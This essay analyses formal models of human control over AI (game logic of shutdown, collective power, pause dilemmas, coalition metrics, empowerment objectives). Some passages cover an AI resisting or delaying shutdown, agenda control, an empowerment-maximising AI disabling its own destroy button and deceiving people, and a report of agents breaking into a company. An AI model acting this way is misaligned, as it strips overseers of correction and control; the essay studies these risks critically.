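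Fifty states is very few for a model of an institution. If each of the five council members can be unaware, alerted, ready or unavailable, and the AI can be running, halted or lost, the model has 3,072 states, even before adding staff, messages, legal deadlines and backup systems. Ordinary ATL with perfect information could handle a model of that size, but that assumption is a poor one here because some council members may not have heard the alarm.

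The voting study suggests a more practical approach. It specifies the voter's strategies by hand and uses the model checker UPPAAL only to confirm that they work, which took at most a few seconds per strategy. An oversight body that already has an emergency procedure could likewise use a verifier to check whether that procedure works, instead of whether any procedure would.

### What a small model must preserve

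Any model a tool can handle leaves out most of the real system. A proof that the offices can ensure a halt in the small model also applies to a more detailed one if three conditions hold.

- Every detailed state corresponds to a state of the small model with the same labels, so a state labelled *halt* really is a halt.
- Whenever the offices have a joint action in the small model, they have a joint action in each corresponding detailed state that carries it out.
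- Whatever the other players do in reply, the next detailed state corresponds to one that the others could have brought about in the small model.

Under these conditions, the offices can follow the small model's strategy by translating each action. Every detailed course of events then matches one in the small model, where the goal holds. Computer scientists call this correspondence an alternating simulation.

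The small model may therefore make the offices weaker than they are and the AI stronger, but never the reverse. The proof still holds if the model leaves out a backup switch that the offices could use, but it may fail in reality if the model leaves out the AI's ability to delay a shutdown order. The same rule applies to ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F *lost*, the claim that the AI cannot force a loss of control. If the AI cannot force one even in a model that makes it too strong and people too weak, the real AI cannot either.

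Some formulas combine an ability with its later absence, such as "The offices have the power now, but some course of events takes it away." A model that understates the offices' abilities might show a loss of power that would never happen. To be sure of the whole formula, the modeller has to avoid both understating and overstating those abilities.

With imperfect information, the members must also be able to translate the small model's actions into real ones using only what they know. Suppose the small model merges *runA* and *runB* into a single state *run*, with a joint action "choose the working window". This action corresponds to A in one detailed state and B in the other. Offices that cannot tell the two states apart don't know which to take, so the proof does not carry over to the detailed model.

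Time causes a similar problem. In the small model, "choose A" takes one step. If the real procedure requires officials to confirm the alarm, identify themselves and send an order, the AI could act between these steps, and the detailed model has to include those moves. A proof that the system halts "in the next state" then becomes, at best, a proof that it halts when the procedure is complete.

Even if the ability carries over, the strategy may exceed its length limit. Dividing one action into smaller ones lengthened the voter's strategy from 15 symbols to 29. A certificate that an office needs only two rules should therefore come with a description of what each action involves, and someone should time the staff as they carry out the actions.

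## Does having a strategy amount to being in control?

Suppose the two offices can coordinate and know what to do. They share the rule "always A", they know that window A works, and their staff have practised the procedure. When the AI resists, both offices wait because each minister thinks a halt would eliminate too many jobs. They lose control of the system, although φ, the claim that the offices can ensure a halt, was true until that moment.

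One could say that people were in control of the system until then because they could have halted it at any time, but one could also say that they weren't, because they would not have halted it no matter what the AI did. Someone who thinks control means steering might add that people had stopped controlling the system long before, since they had left it alone for years.

### Power that nobody uses

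The best reason to identify control with ability is that people often have powers they do not use. Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, wanted a framework precise enough to investigate how far a "power elite" dominates a country. Counting the decisions such an elite has imposed would not answer that question, because others may give way before it has to impose anything.

Republican political philosophers, who define freedom as the absence of domination, rely on a similar point. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) presents their standard example, a benevolent master who lets a slave do as he wants. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he acts only with the master's permission. Similarly, a doorkeeper who leaves every door open can still shut one. If the master and the doorkeeper have power, so do two offices that let an AI system run and could halt it.

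People can even have power they do not want. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, gives the example of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. He could refuse to use it, but he could not get rid of it without legal reform. Abizadeh tests whether someone has power over an outcome by asking whether it would come about if that person favoured it.

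This test separates power from luck. If people like what an AI system does, but it would act the same way if they came to hate its behavior, they are lucky but have no power over it. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes the political theorist Keith Dowding's definition of an actor's power as the probability of getting what the actor wants across possible changes in everyone else's preferences. ATL is stricter, because the strategy has to succeed whatever the others do.

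Abizadeh's test and the ATL formula can still give different results. In one of his examples, a household god arranges things so that whenever a master tries to treat a slave badly, he treats her well, and vice versa. The master has an action for each outcome, so by ATL's definition he can ensure either. But until he discovers the arrangement, he never gets the outcome he wants. An operator whose "stop" and "start" buttons had swapped labels would be in the same position.

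### Can an unorganised crowd hold power?

The condition "if they favoured it" is harder to interpret for a group. Simpson describes three masters, any two of whom could interfere with a slave together, though none can do so alone. In one version, one master is ready to interfere but the other two are benevolent and refuse. In another, all three are benevolent. Simpson argues that the slave is unfree in both, because he depends on the masters' goodwill and has good reason to ingratiate himself with them.

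Simpson tests for collective power by imagining that every member of a group wills an outcome and coordinates with the others, while everyone else's will stays fixed as far as possible. If the outcome follows, the group has the power to bring it about, provided that its members could in fact coordinate. He argues that a group can have such a power even when no individual does. If a nuclear launch requires three officials to turn their keys at the same moment, only the three together have the power to launch. Holidaymakers on a beach who could rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain have that power before anyone links arms.

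Simpson's test is stricter than ATL about the members but more lenient about outsiders. In the pessimistic version of the two-office example, a resisting AI defeats even a matched shutdown, so φ is false. But if the AI is in fact disposed to comply, offices that can coordinate pass Simpson's test, because the test holds the AI's will fixed.

Simpson argues against the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that citizens are free only if the people can resist the state. Like the three masters, the people are not an organised body. If unorganised groups have power, the people can resist the state, but they can also overpower any individual. If such groups have no power, nobody can keep the state in check. Simpson concludes that individuals are unfree in both cases.

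Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that some unorganised groups have power and others do not. They consider a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her together. But Lovett and Pettit hold that even if two neighbours want to, they lack the ability unless both know they share this wish and they have a common plan, such as a place to meet. Sounding each other out is risky, because in a healthy society a person who proposes such an attack is likely to end up isolated.

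Lovett and Pettit contrast the neighbours with the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells a black customer to leave, the others will help force him out. They are a "capable team", meaning if they wished to act together, they would know that they shared this wish and know a way to act on it. They dominate the black customer whether or not they eject him.

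A team can be capable without actually wishing to act, so this is still a theory of control as ability. But it makes ability depend on facts that an ATL model usually leaves out. By Lovett and Pettit's standard, the people can resist an abusive government if protesters can expect others to back them. They can lose this ability if the government intimidates them or they become too indifferent to join a protest, even if their numbers and the actions open to each of them stay the same.

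The ability also depends on the purpose. Citizens whose norms lead them to support a protest against the government would condemn a mob that picked on one person, so they can be a capable team for the protest but not for the mob. A model that records only how many people must act together would treat the two cases alike. To assess the claim that the public could stop using an AI system, we would have to ask whether someone who gave it up could expect others to follow.

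This dispute may have no clear winner. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to say definitively. Lovett and Pettit concede that three masters might become a capable team so easily that the slave has reason to fear them anyway.

It is prudent to use both tests for safety claims. Lovett and Pettit's test is better for deciding whether people can stop an AI, because a public that still has to discover its shared wish may act too late. Simpson's is better for deciding who might help an AI escape control, because a group that is not yet ready to act may soon be ready.

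### Would the group act if it had reason to?

Lovett and Pettit ask what a group could do should it wish to. A stricter view of control also asks whether it would come to wish it when it had good reason. Take the version of the two-office example in which waiting is safe, and let an alarm sound in the round after the AI resists. Write a and b for the strategies that the two offices will in fact follow. The stricter claim is then:

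∀z (1,a)(2,b)(AI,z) G(*alarm* → F *halt*)

The claim that every alarm leads to a halt, whatever the AI does, depends on the strategies the two offices follow. It is true if both choose A on an alarm and otherwise wait, even if the alarm never sounds, and false if both would wait through any alarm. φ is true in both cases because it requires only that a good strategy exists, not that the offices follow it. For the same reason, φ stays true if the AI manipulates the ministers into never ordering a halt.

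One argument for the stricter view is that it describes what other people rely on. A driver's ability to brake keeps a pedestrian safe only if the driver would use it when the pedestrian stepped into the road. Chin and colleagues likewise ask both whether there is enough physical power to intervene and whether the decision-making would use it.

Pettit's theory supports the opposite view. As Simpson explains it, a master who is morally committed to leaving his slave alone still has the power to interfere, because only an external check can remove it. By the same reasoning, ministers who have resolved never to halt an AI can still halt it. That seems right for deciding whether to blame them for failing to act, but their ability to halt the AI does little for people who were counting on them to use it.

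The stricter view also requires someone to decide what counts as a reason to act. Offices that shut down a hospital's AI at every false alarm would satisfy the formula, but few people would call that good control.

### Two developers who could pause

A group may fail to act even when all its members want the result, because each would rather the others made the sacrifice. Suppose two AI developers would both prefer that both pause training than that neither does. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with developer 1's first.

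| | Developer 2 pauses | Developer 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer 1 continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two developers can together ensure that both pause, so the ability formula is true. But each developer gets more by continuing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, continuing gives a payoff of 4 and pausing gives 3. If the other continues, continuing gives 1 and pausing gives 0. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

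The offices can solve their problem of choosing a window by talking, because once they have agreed on A, neither gains by choosing B. Talking is not enough for the developers, because each still gains by breaking an agreement to pause. ATL does not capture this difference because it does not assign payoffs to individual members of a coalition.

A penalty of more than 1 for continuing would make pausing the better choice whatever the other developer does. If inspectors caught only a fifth of violations, the penalty would have to exceed 5. According to *Power and Luck*, Dowding distinguishes "outcome power", the ability to help bring about outcomes, from "social power", the ability to do so by deliberately changing other people's incentives. The developers have the outcome power to pause, but they may not use it until someone with social power, such as a government, gives them enough incentive.

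Repeated dealings can sometimes replace a penalty. Suppose each developer pauses for as long as the other does, but continues forever after a breach. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. A breach brings no net gain if the developers value each round at least a third as much as the one before. The arrangement fails, though, if a single round's head start decides the race, or if a developer can train in secret.

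In the council of five, members may leave it to their colleagues to vote for a halt. Suppose a halt is worth 3 to each member, and voting for it lowers the voter's payoff by 1 through lost popularity. Under the three-vote rule, if exactly three members vote for a halt, each of them gets 2 and the other two get 3. None of the five would gain by changing their vote, but there are ten possible trios, and each member would rather be outside the one that votes for the halt.

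Under unanimity, a halt needs every member's vote, so nobody can leave it to the others. The rule that tolerates more defectors therefore also gives members more reason not to vote. Under either rule, it is also stable for nobody to vote, since a lone vote lowers the voter's payoff by 1 and achieves nothing.

Events in 2026 partly fit the developers' payoffs. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer with a large lead loses less by pausing alone. If pausing alone were worth 2 to the leader instead of 0, the leader would do better to pause than to continue, even if its rival continued. The new policy made Anthropic less likely to pause, but it didn't change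 what the developers could do together.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that broke it might damage its reputation, but the accord itself adds no penalty that would make a joint pause stable.

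Other events fit the payoffs in the table less well. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. A developer that fears what its own system might do can have reason to pause alone, so the industry's payoffs are not always those in the table.

### Powers that lapse

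Those who think control requires actual steering can argue that people may lose a power by not using it. In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators' skills and awareness decline as a machine does more, leaving them poorly prepared to intervene when they most need to.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents. Users who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers come to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who rely on AI while learning a task may never acquire the skills needed to check its work.

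Mitchell and colleagues review other people's studies to support a position, and the evidence is uneven. Some of it comes from research on chatbots and earlier automation, and some from programmers' own reports. In one early finding, people who wrote essays with a language model showed decreased brain connectivity, but this is weak evidence of whether they could supervise an agent. A more direct test would be to plant errors in agents' work and measure how many the same overseers catch before and after a year in the job.

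*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how whole societies could lose influence in a similar way. People influence economies and states explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need their work. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

If AI did most of this work, people might keep their formal rights but lose much of their influence. A strike has little force if the employer can use AI instead, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Competition could also push firms to give up strict human oversight. People who expect machines to take over a task have less reason to learn it, which makes it harder to manage without the machines later. Kulveit and colleagues base this possible future on arguments about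 incentives, not on a measured decline.

People can have implicit influence without following a strategy, so an ability formula does not represent it directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* distinguishes theories that define power by what particular actors do or could do from theories in which power shapes what actions are possible. ATL belongs to the first group. It can show what people are able to do in a given system, but the modeller has to work out how the system would change if it no longer depended on them.

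ATL can represent a lapse if the modeller includes its causes. In the version of the two-office example where waiting is safe, suppose the offices can also hold a drill, which leaves the system running. After ten consecutive rounds without a drill, the last trained staff leave, nobody can train successors, and even a matched choice no longer halts the system. If the offices only wait, φ becomes false after ten rounds, even if the AI always complies. If they hold a drill every fifth round, they keep their power to halt the system while it keeps running. In a model without drills or departures, φ would be true throughout in both cases.

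The danger of disuse is a good reason to practise, but people can practise without changing the system's course. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue, and that developers build points of friction into the agents' operation.

Constant steering can be a sign of weak control. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes and carry them out without being told. A lesser mafioso has less control, so he has to monitor the details himself and plead with people or bribe them.

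### Control that ATL overlooks

By ATL's standard, the godfather has little power, because his henchmen are outside the coalition and his strategy has to work even if they all refuse to obey. The same applies to café customers. Kulveit and colleagues observe that consumers in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because many farmers, transport workers and baristas help supply it, mostly out of self-interest. But if a barista is free to refuse, the formula "this customer can ensure that she gets a coffee" is false.

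The political theorists Brian Barry and Dowding, whom Abizadeh criticises, would also deny the godfather's power, but for a different reason. They hold that people who merely benefit from what others do are lucky, not powerful. By Abizadeh's test, he does have power if the henchmen would do something else as soon as he wanted it, because the outcome then depends on his wishes even though he does nothing.

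People could have this kind of power over an AI system that reliably adapts to what they want, but the power will not appear in a model that treats the AI as an opponent. It is more than luck, but less secure than an off switch because it lasts only as long as the AI remains responsive.

Even republicans, who want protection against every possible change in other people's wills, do not demand certainty. Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible and want interference to be as unlikely as possible in each scenario. They consider people well enough protected if they can look others in the eye without reason for fear. In ATL, a coalition has an ability only if it has a strategy that guarantees the result. Suppose a shutdown order must pass through 20 officials outside the coalition, each of whom independently carries out orders 99.9 per cent of the time. The order gets through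 about 98 per cent of the time, but the ability formula is false.

A modeller can correct this by moving the officials into the coalition, but needs a reason to trust them. Simpson's discussion of social norms suggests that it is hard to find a reason that doesn't rely on somebody else. He argues that disapproval alone stops some theft but not all, so norms also need people who will impose material penalties. An official may obey because a court would punish refusal, but then control also depends on the court doing its job. Simpson concludes that freedom ultimately depends on civic virtue, meaning people's own resistance to the temptation to wrong others. Human control of AI seems to depend on a similar virtue in the people who run its institutions.

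The mere chance that an official will refuse is therefore a poor reason to treat them as an opponent. There is a much better reason to do so if the AI or a rival government could bribe or threaten them.

### What follows from ability and inability

The table lists some conclusions people might draw from a proof and the further premise each one needs. Even with that premise, the conclusion is only as reliable as the world model.

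| The proof | The conclusion | The further premise |
|---|---|---|
| the offices can ensure a halt | they will halt the system if it resists | they would act on an alarm |
| the developers can ensure a joint pause | they will keep to one | neither gains by breaking it |
| the offices can ensure a halt now | they can still do so next year | they have kept the skills and equipment, and the AI is not yet *lost* |
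| the offices cannot ensure a halt | no halt will occur | the AI or someone else will prevent it |
| the AI cannot ensure *lost* | the system will not be lost | people will make the choices that prevent it |

A proof that the offices *cannot* ensure a halt carries over to stricter accounts of control. If no joint strategy works against everything the AI might do, the one the offices actually follow won't either, however well motivated they are. The result still holds if the real offices know less or coordinate worse than the model assumes, but not if the model leaves out something they could do, such as cutting a cable. It also doesn't rule out control that relies on the AI's compliance, or a randomised strategy that nearly always succeeds.

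A proof that no course of events leads to a halt is stronger. If the model includes everything that people and the AI could do, such a proof shows that nobody controls whether the system halts. This holds whether control means ability, readiness to act or actual steering.

A proof that the AI cannot ensure *lost* is less reassuring than a proof that no course of events leads to *lost*, because it assumes that people might make the best possible reply. If they would rather leave the burden to others, or have forgotten how to act, the AI can resist and the system is lost anyway. The second proof would hold whatever the offices choose.

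## What do graded measures of collective power add?

An ATL ability formula is false both for a group whose best plan fails once in a thousand attempts and for a group whose every plan always fails. Probabilistic ATL, which Chen and Lu introduced in 2007, distinguishes these groups by requiring a minimum probability of success instead of certainty. In its game structures, a joint choice fixes the probability of each possible next state, whereas in ATL it fixes a single next state. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥p F *halt* is true if coalition C has a joint strategy under which the system halts with probability at least p, whatever the other players do.

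If a matched shutdown in the two-office example fails once in a thousand attempts and the AI then escapes, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩≥0.999 F *halt* is true at *run*, while the same formula with 0.9995 is false. The modeller no longer has to treat nature as an opponent or as a member of the coalition. In the voting model of Berthon and colleagues, for example, a voter's request to shred a receipt may fail, and the transition function gives the probability of failure. The modeller can treat the 20 officials who pass on a shutdown order the same way, provided they fail only by accident. If the AI can bribe even one of them, the guaranteed probability is 0.

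In the two-server game, H can choose a server by tossing a fair coin and halt the system with probability 1/2 whatever the AI does, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩≥1/2 F *halt* is true. A coin biased 60 to 40 guarantees a halt with probability only 0.4, because the AI can pick the server that H chooses less often. The AI can also toss a fair coin, which keeps the probability of a halt at 1/2 however H plays. ATL can state only that neither side can force its result, whereas a graded measure gives the probability of a halt when both sides play optimally, which here is 1/2. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a value exists for every one-round game with finitely many actions in which two sides have opposite aims and each can coordinate its random choices.

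When the AI guards one window, a probabilistic formula gives two offices only a 1/4 chance of success if each randomises independently. To give them the 1/2 chance they would have as a unit, the modeller has to explicitly add a shared secret schedule.

The thresholds make verification harder. Berthon and colleagues report that model checking for probabilistic ATL is in NP ∩ co-NP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs, but the strategies may need infinite memory. With natural strategies (short lists of rules) that never randomise, the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. Their best method for natural strategies that may randomise needs exponential space.

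A formula in probabilistic ATL still states only that a good enough plan exists. In the original two-office example, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩≥1 F *halt* is true even if the offices have no rule for choosing a window. The threshold measures how reliable the best plan is, not whether people would find or follow it.

### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposes a measure of who holds decision-making power and how that changes as AI systems take on more roles. The measure builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive for one option over another if the group chooses the first whenever every member of the coalition prefers it, whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal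 if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. They also describe three ways people lose influence. People may leave decision-making roles (disenfranchisement), AI systems may join the deciding group (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems may shape which options reach the people who decide (agenda control).

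If the council of five keeps its three-vote rule while its seats pass one at a time to AI systems, there are ten minimal coalitions at every stage, each with three members.

| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions of humans only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Minimal coalition size stays at three throughout, so the change shows only in who belongs to the coalitions. The number of human-only coalitions drops most when the first seat goes to an AI, though the remaining people can still decide everything, even if one of them doesn't join. When the third seat goes to an AI, only one more human-only coalition is lost, but after that people cannot decide anything without an AI's vote. The decline therefore slows just before people lose the ability to decide on their own.

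Disenfranchisement produces the opposite pattern. Suppose two of the five members retire, nobody replaces them, and a majority of the remaining three decides. The smallest coalition that can decide then shrinks from three members to two, while its members are all still human.

Agenda control is harder to detect. Suppose all five members are human, the options are *halt*, *restrict* and *continue*, and an AI without a vote chooses which two go to the council. Any three members can still decide between those two, so a count based on votes alone shows no loss of power. But no group of members can ensure a halt, because the AI can leave that option out. If all five prefer *halt* to *restrict* and *restrict* to *continue*, the AI can get *restrict* but not *continue*. To capture this, the analyst has to include the choice of agenda in the procedure. Boudreaux, in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes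 Over?* (2026), calls agenda control the subtlest of the three, since people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

A decisive coalition resembles a winning coalition in ATL, but it depends on preferences rather than actions. Two offices that both prefer a halt may still choose different windows. A voting rule that takes preferences as input cannot represent that mistake, so counting coalitions can overstate the offices' power, just as ATL does. ATL also models plans over many steps against opponents who respond, whereas a list of decisive coalitions describes a procedure at one moment. However, an auditor can often compile such a list from an organisation's rules without modelling everything that might happen afterwards.

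Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, and they propose monitoring how far an institution is from it. Without the composition metric, this distance is a poor warning sign, because a five-person council that requires unanimity for every decision is already in that state, with the whole council as its single minimal coalition.

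The structure also does not by itself make the end state irreversible, since a unanimous council can vote to change its own rules. Boudreaux's reasons for expecting irreversibility are informal: the AI systems would have to choose to return power, people might lack the skills to take it back, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. Gafni (2025) offers some mathematical support with a result about voting rules. He calls a rule self-maintaining if no vote held under it could replace it with another rule, and proves that in one setting, with independent and unbiased preferences, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining. In that setting, people who share power can therefore vote to give it up, while a dictator has no reason to vote for a replacement. However, the theorem is not about AI, and real constitutions often make amendments harder to pass than ordinary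 decisions.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. Such a rule could still let an AI veto every decision. If four people and one AI must agree unanimously, for example, the only decisive coalition is 80 per cent human, but it includes the AI. A better requirement is that at least one decisive coalition contain no AI and that none consist of AI alone.

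RAND is also developing "agency audits". Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is ambiguous because it falls both when people stop paying attention and when the recommendations improve. Planted errors would help distinguish these two causes here as well.

### Measuring how many goals a person can reach

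Another approach starts from individuals and predictions of what they will do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want AI systems to pursue human power as their objective. The AI considers a wide range of possible goals, each a set of states, and estimates how likely a person would be to reach each one, rather than trying to guess what the person wants.

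In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a revised, four-level version from axioms like those of welfare economics.

- **Capability.** C(g, s) is person h's capability to reach goal g from state s. It equals 1 if s is already in g, and 0 if s is a final state outside g. Otherwise it is γ times the expected capability at the next state, where γ is a discount factor just below 1.
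- **Individual power.** I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ, summed over the person's possible goals.
- **Present power.** P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI(s)), summed over people.
- **Long-term power.** L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵘ 2^(−ηP(sᵤ)))^ρ], where u counts steps into the future, sᵤ is the state after u steps, γᵣ is the AI's own discount factor and E is the average over possible futures.

Apart from the discount, C is the probability of reaching the goal. The calculation uses predictions of how the person acts when pursuing that goal, how other people act on average across all the goals they might have, and what the AI does. A person who is certain to reach whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of individual power.

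The other parameters express value judgements. A ζ above 1 favours reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes is worth 0 bits. A positive ξ gives priority to people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have P = 0, and if one of them loses that bit, P is negative however much the other gains. Positive η and ρ penalise unevenness over time and uncertainty. With η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, 1 bit in each of two periods gives L = 0, while 3 bits followed by none gives about −0.17.

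In the two-office example, the ATL formula is true whether or not the offices have a rule for choosing a window, but a graded measure shows that a rule can increase each office's power. Consider a single round with a compliant AI, in which each office wants either a halt or continued operation, with equal probability. An office can always secure continued operation by waiting, so its capability for that goal is 1. For a halt, it needs the other office to want one too (probability 1/2) and to choose the same window (another 1/2 if they have no rule). Its capability for a halt is therefore 1/4, and its individual power with ζ = 2 is log₂(1 + 1/16), or 0.09 bits. If the offices adopt the rule "always A", the capability for a halt rises to 1/2 and the power to 0.32 bits.

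The measure also depends on what people know. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, an AI can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the AI does not reveal what the buttons do, the person can only guess, so each task has a probability of 1/2 and the person has −1 bit of power. If the AI commits to a meaning for each button, a perfectly rational person has 1 bit. For someone who presses the right button with probability p, labelling the buttons gives more power than doing task A when 2p² > 1, or p is above about 0.71.

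### What an AI would do with this objective

The 2025 paper tests the idea in a small gridworld with one robot and one simulated human, who is behind a locked door. The human's goal is to reach a particular square, but the robot does not know which one. The robot treats every open square as a possible goal and learns by trial and error which actions increase the human's long-term power. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

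This supports the modest claim that a machine can learn to help without knowing what someone wants. It doesn't test the parts of the measure that concern groups, because there was only one human. The door also made the task easy, since opening it gave access to many new squares at once. The 2026 paper has no experiments but proves results about several toy situations.

In one example, an AI decides how many times to ask for confirmation before it carries out an order. With a 10 per cent error rate and γ = 0.99, the 2025 paper recommends asking twice and the 2026 paper recommends asking once, because the earlier formula left out the delay during the final, successful round of confirmations. With that delay included, the person's capability is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two.

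Another of Heitzig and Potham's results is more troubling for human control. A person can pause the AI with one button and destroy it with another, and the AI decides which buttons work. For most parameter values, the AI would disable the destroy button, because destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help. In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI active and 90 without it. A working pause button adds 1 bit, but each paused step reduces power by 10, so the AI leaves the button on only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven.

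Heitzig and Potham doubt that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when measured human power increases. But an AI that disables its own off switch because it considers itself useful is a standard example of what human control should prevent. If *halt* means a permanent shutdown, the AI would increase measured power by making the ability formula false.

### Dependence on a model of human behaviour

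Capability is only as accurate as the predictions used to calculate it. Suppose an AI chooses how many options to offer a person who often picks the wrong one from a long list. Heitzig and Potham model these mistakes with a rationality parameter β. When ζ = 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, which is about 6 for β = 2. The person then picks the intended option 60 per cent of the time and has 1.1 bits of power.

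An AI that wrongly assumed β = 4 would offer about 54 options and calculate that the person had 3.8 bits, but the person would choose correctly only 12 per cent of the time and have −0.3 bits. The AI would have reduced the person's power while calculating a large gain. Heitzig and Potham warn of world models that are "convenient" but inaccurate, especially about human behaviour. They call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the approach fail. They also suggest that the AI should only tend to choose high-scoring actions, so that it does not exploit every error in the measure.

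An ATL proof needs no such predictions, so a bad theory of psychology is less likely to invalidate it.

The measure also has to predict the AI's behavior, so, like Simpson's test of collective power, it counts help that the AI could withdraw. If an AI could defeat even a matched shutdown but its policy is to comply, the offices score as though they had a reliable switch. The 2025 version is more cautious when it predicts the person's choices. It assumes she expects the worst action that the AI's commitments still allow, which gives the AI a reason to make commitments. But it calculates her chance of success from what the AI will really do.

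The objective could reward the AI for deceiving people about one another. Both papers note that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour where true beliefs would make everyone less likely to reach their goals. That could help two offices match windows, but people who coordinate because an AI has misled them depend on it to keep misleading them.

### Can individual power rise while collective power falls?

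It can, because P depends only on individual powers. In this example, the two offices now share the rule "always A". An AI can do either of two tasks for each office, and the offices can halt it if both choose to. The AI then offers a new arrangement in which each office can have any of four tasks done, but neither shutdown window works any more.

Suppose each office has six possible goals: each of the four tasks, a halt, and continued operation. Each office assumes that the other is equally likely to have any of the six goals, and that the other will choose a halt only if that is its goal. The table gives each office's capabilities in a single round, without discounting.

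| Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| task 1 | 1 | 1 |
| task 2 | 1 | 1 |
| task 3 | 0 | 1 |
| task 4 | 0 | 1 |
| halt | 1/6 | 0 |
| continued operation | 1 | 1 |

With ζ = 2, the capabilities before the change contribute 3 + 1/36 to the sum, which gives each office 1.60 bits. Afterwards they contribute 5, which gives 2.32 bits. With ξ = 1, present power P rises from 0.60 to 1.32, even though the offices lose their ability to ensure a halt. If P is higher in every later period too, L is also higher, so an AI with this objective would favour the change.

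The measure produces this result because it averages over other people's goals as if they were independent. It therefore gives each office a low chance of a halt, even though the two together could guarantee one. In an emergency, both would probably want a halt for the same reason. The problem gets worse as more offices have to agree. With five offices, the chance that the other four all wanted a halt would be 1 in 1,296, and the shared power would add less than a millionth to each office's sum.

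The measure also gives every goal the same weight. Even if each office could rely on the other to want a halt whenever it did, the sum before the change would be 4, still less than 5. Two extra tasks would outweigh the power to stop the system, whatever the tasks were. Splitting one task into ten would make it count for more, so the result depends on how finely the modeller divides the goals. Heitzig and Potham recognise this distortion and discuss deriving the goals from the world model's states, but the weights would then depend on how detailed those states are.

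P is also hard to compare between populations of different sizes. Adding a person with any finite amount of power lowers it. For example, P is 1 for one person with 1 bit of power, 0 for two such people and −1 for four. An AI that maximized P and could influence population size would therefore have a reason to prefer fewer people.

A count of decisive coalitions would detect the loss in the two-office case, because the pair was decisive for a halt before the loss and no human coalition is afterwards. But it would miss what the other measure captures, such as whether the offices have agreed on a window. An overseer who wanted a single score would have to decide how many private options are worth one shared power, and neither approach justifies any particular rate.

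Heitzig and Potham mention, but do not develop, the alternative of calculating power for groups with collective goals as well as for individuals. In the example, the pair's power over the goals "halt" and "continue" would fall from 1 bit to 0. Five people can form 31 groups and an assembly of 101 can form about 2.5 × 10³⁰, so the modeller would have to select the groups that matter, such as those with legal authority to stop the system.

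They also suggest making the AI assume that it might become corrupted. A working shutdown would then protect people's future options, so removing it would lower L. The size of the drop would depend on the assumed risk and on the AI's estimate of whether people would act together in time.

A simpler approach would be to keep the yes-or-no formula as a constraint and let the AI increase P only in ways that leave ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *halt* true. The AI could then offer tasks 3 and 4, but not in exchange for the shutdown windows. The 2026 paper considers a different constraint, under which the AI may serve its user as long as aggregate human power does not fall in the long run. That constraint would allow the exchange, because the offices' power goes up by this measure.
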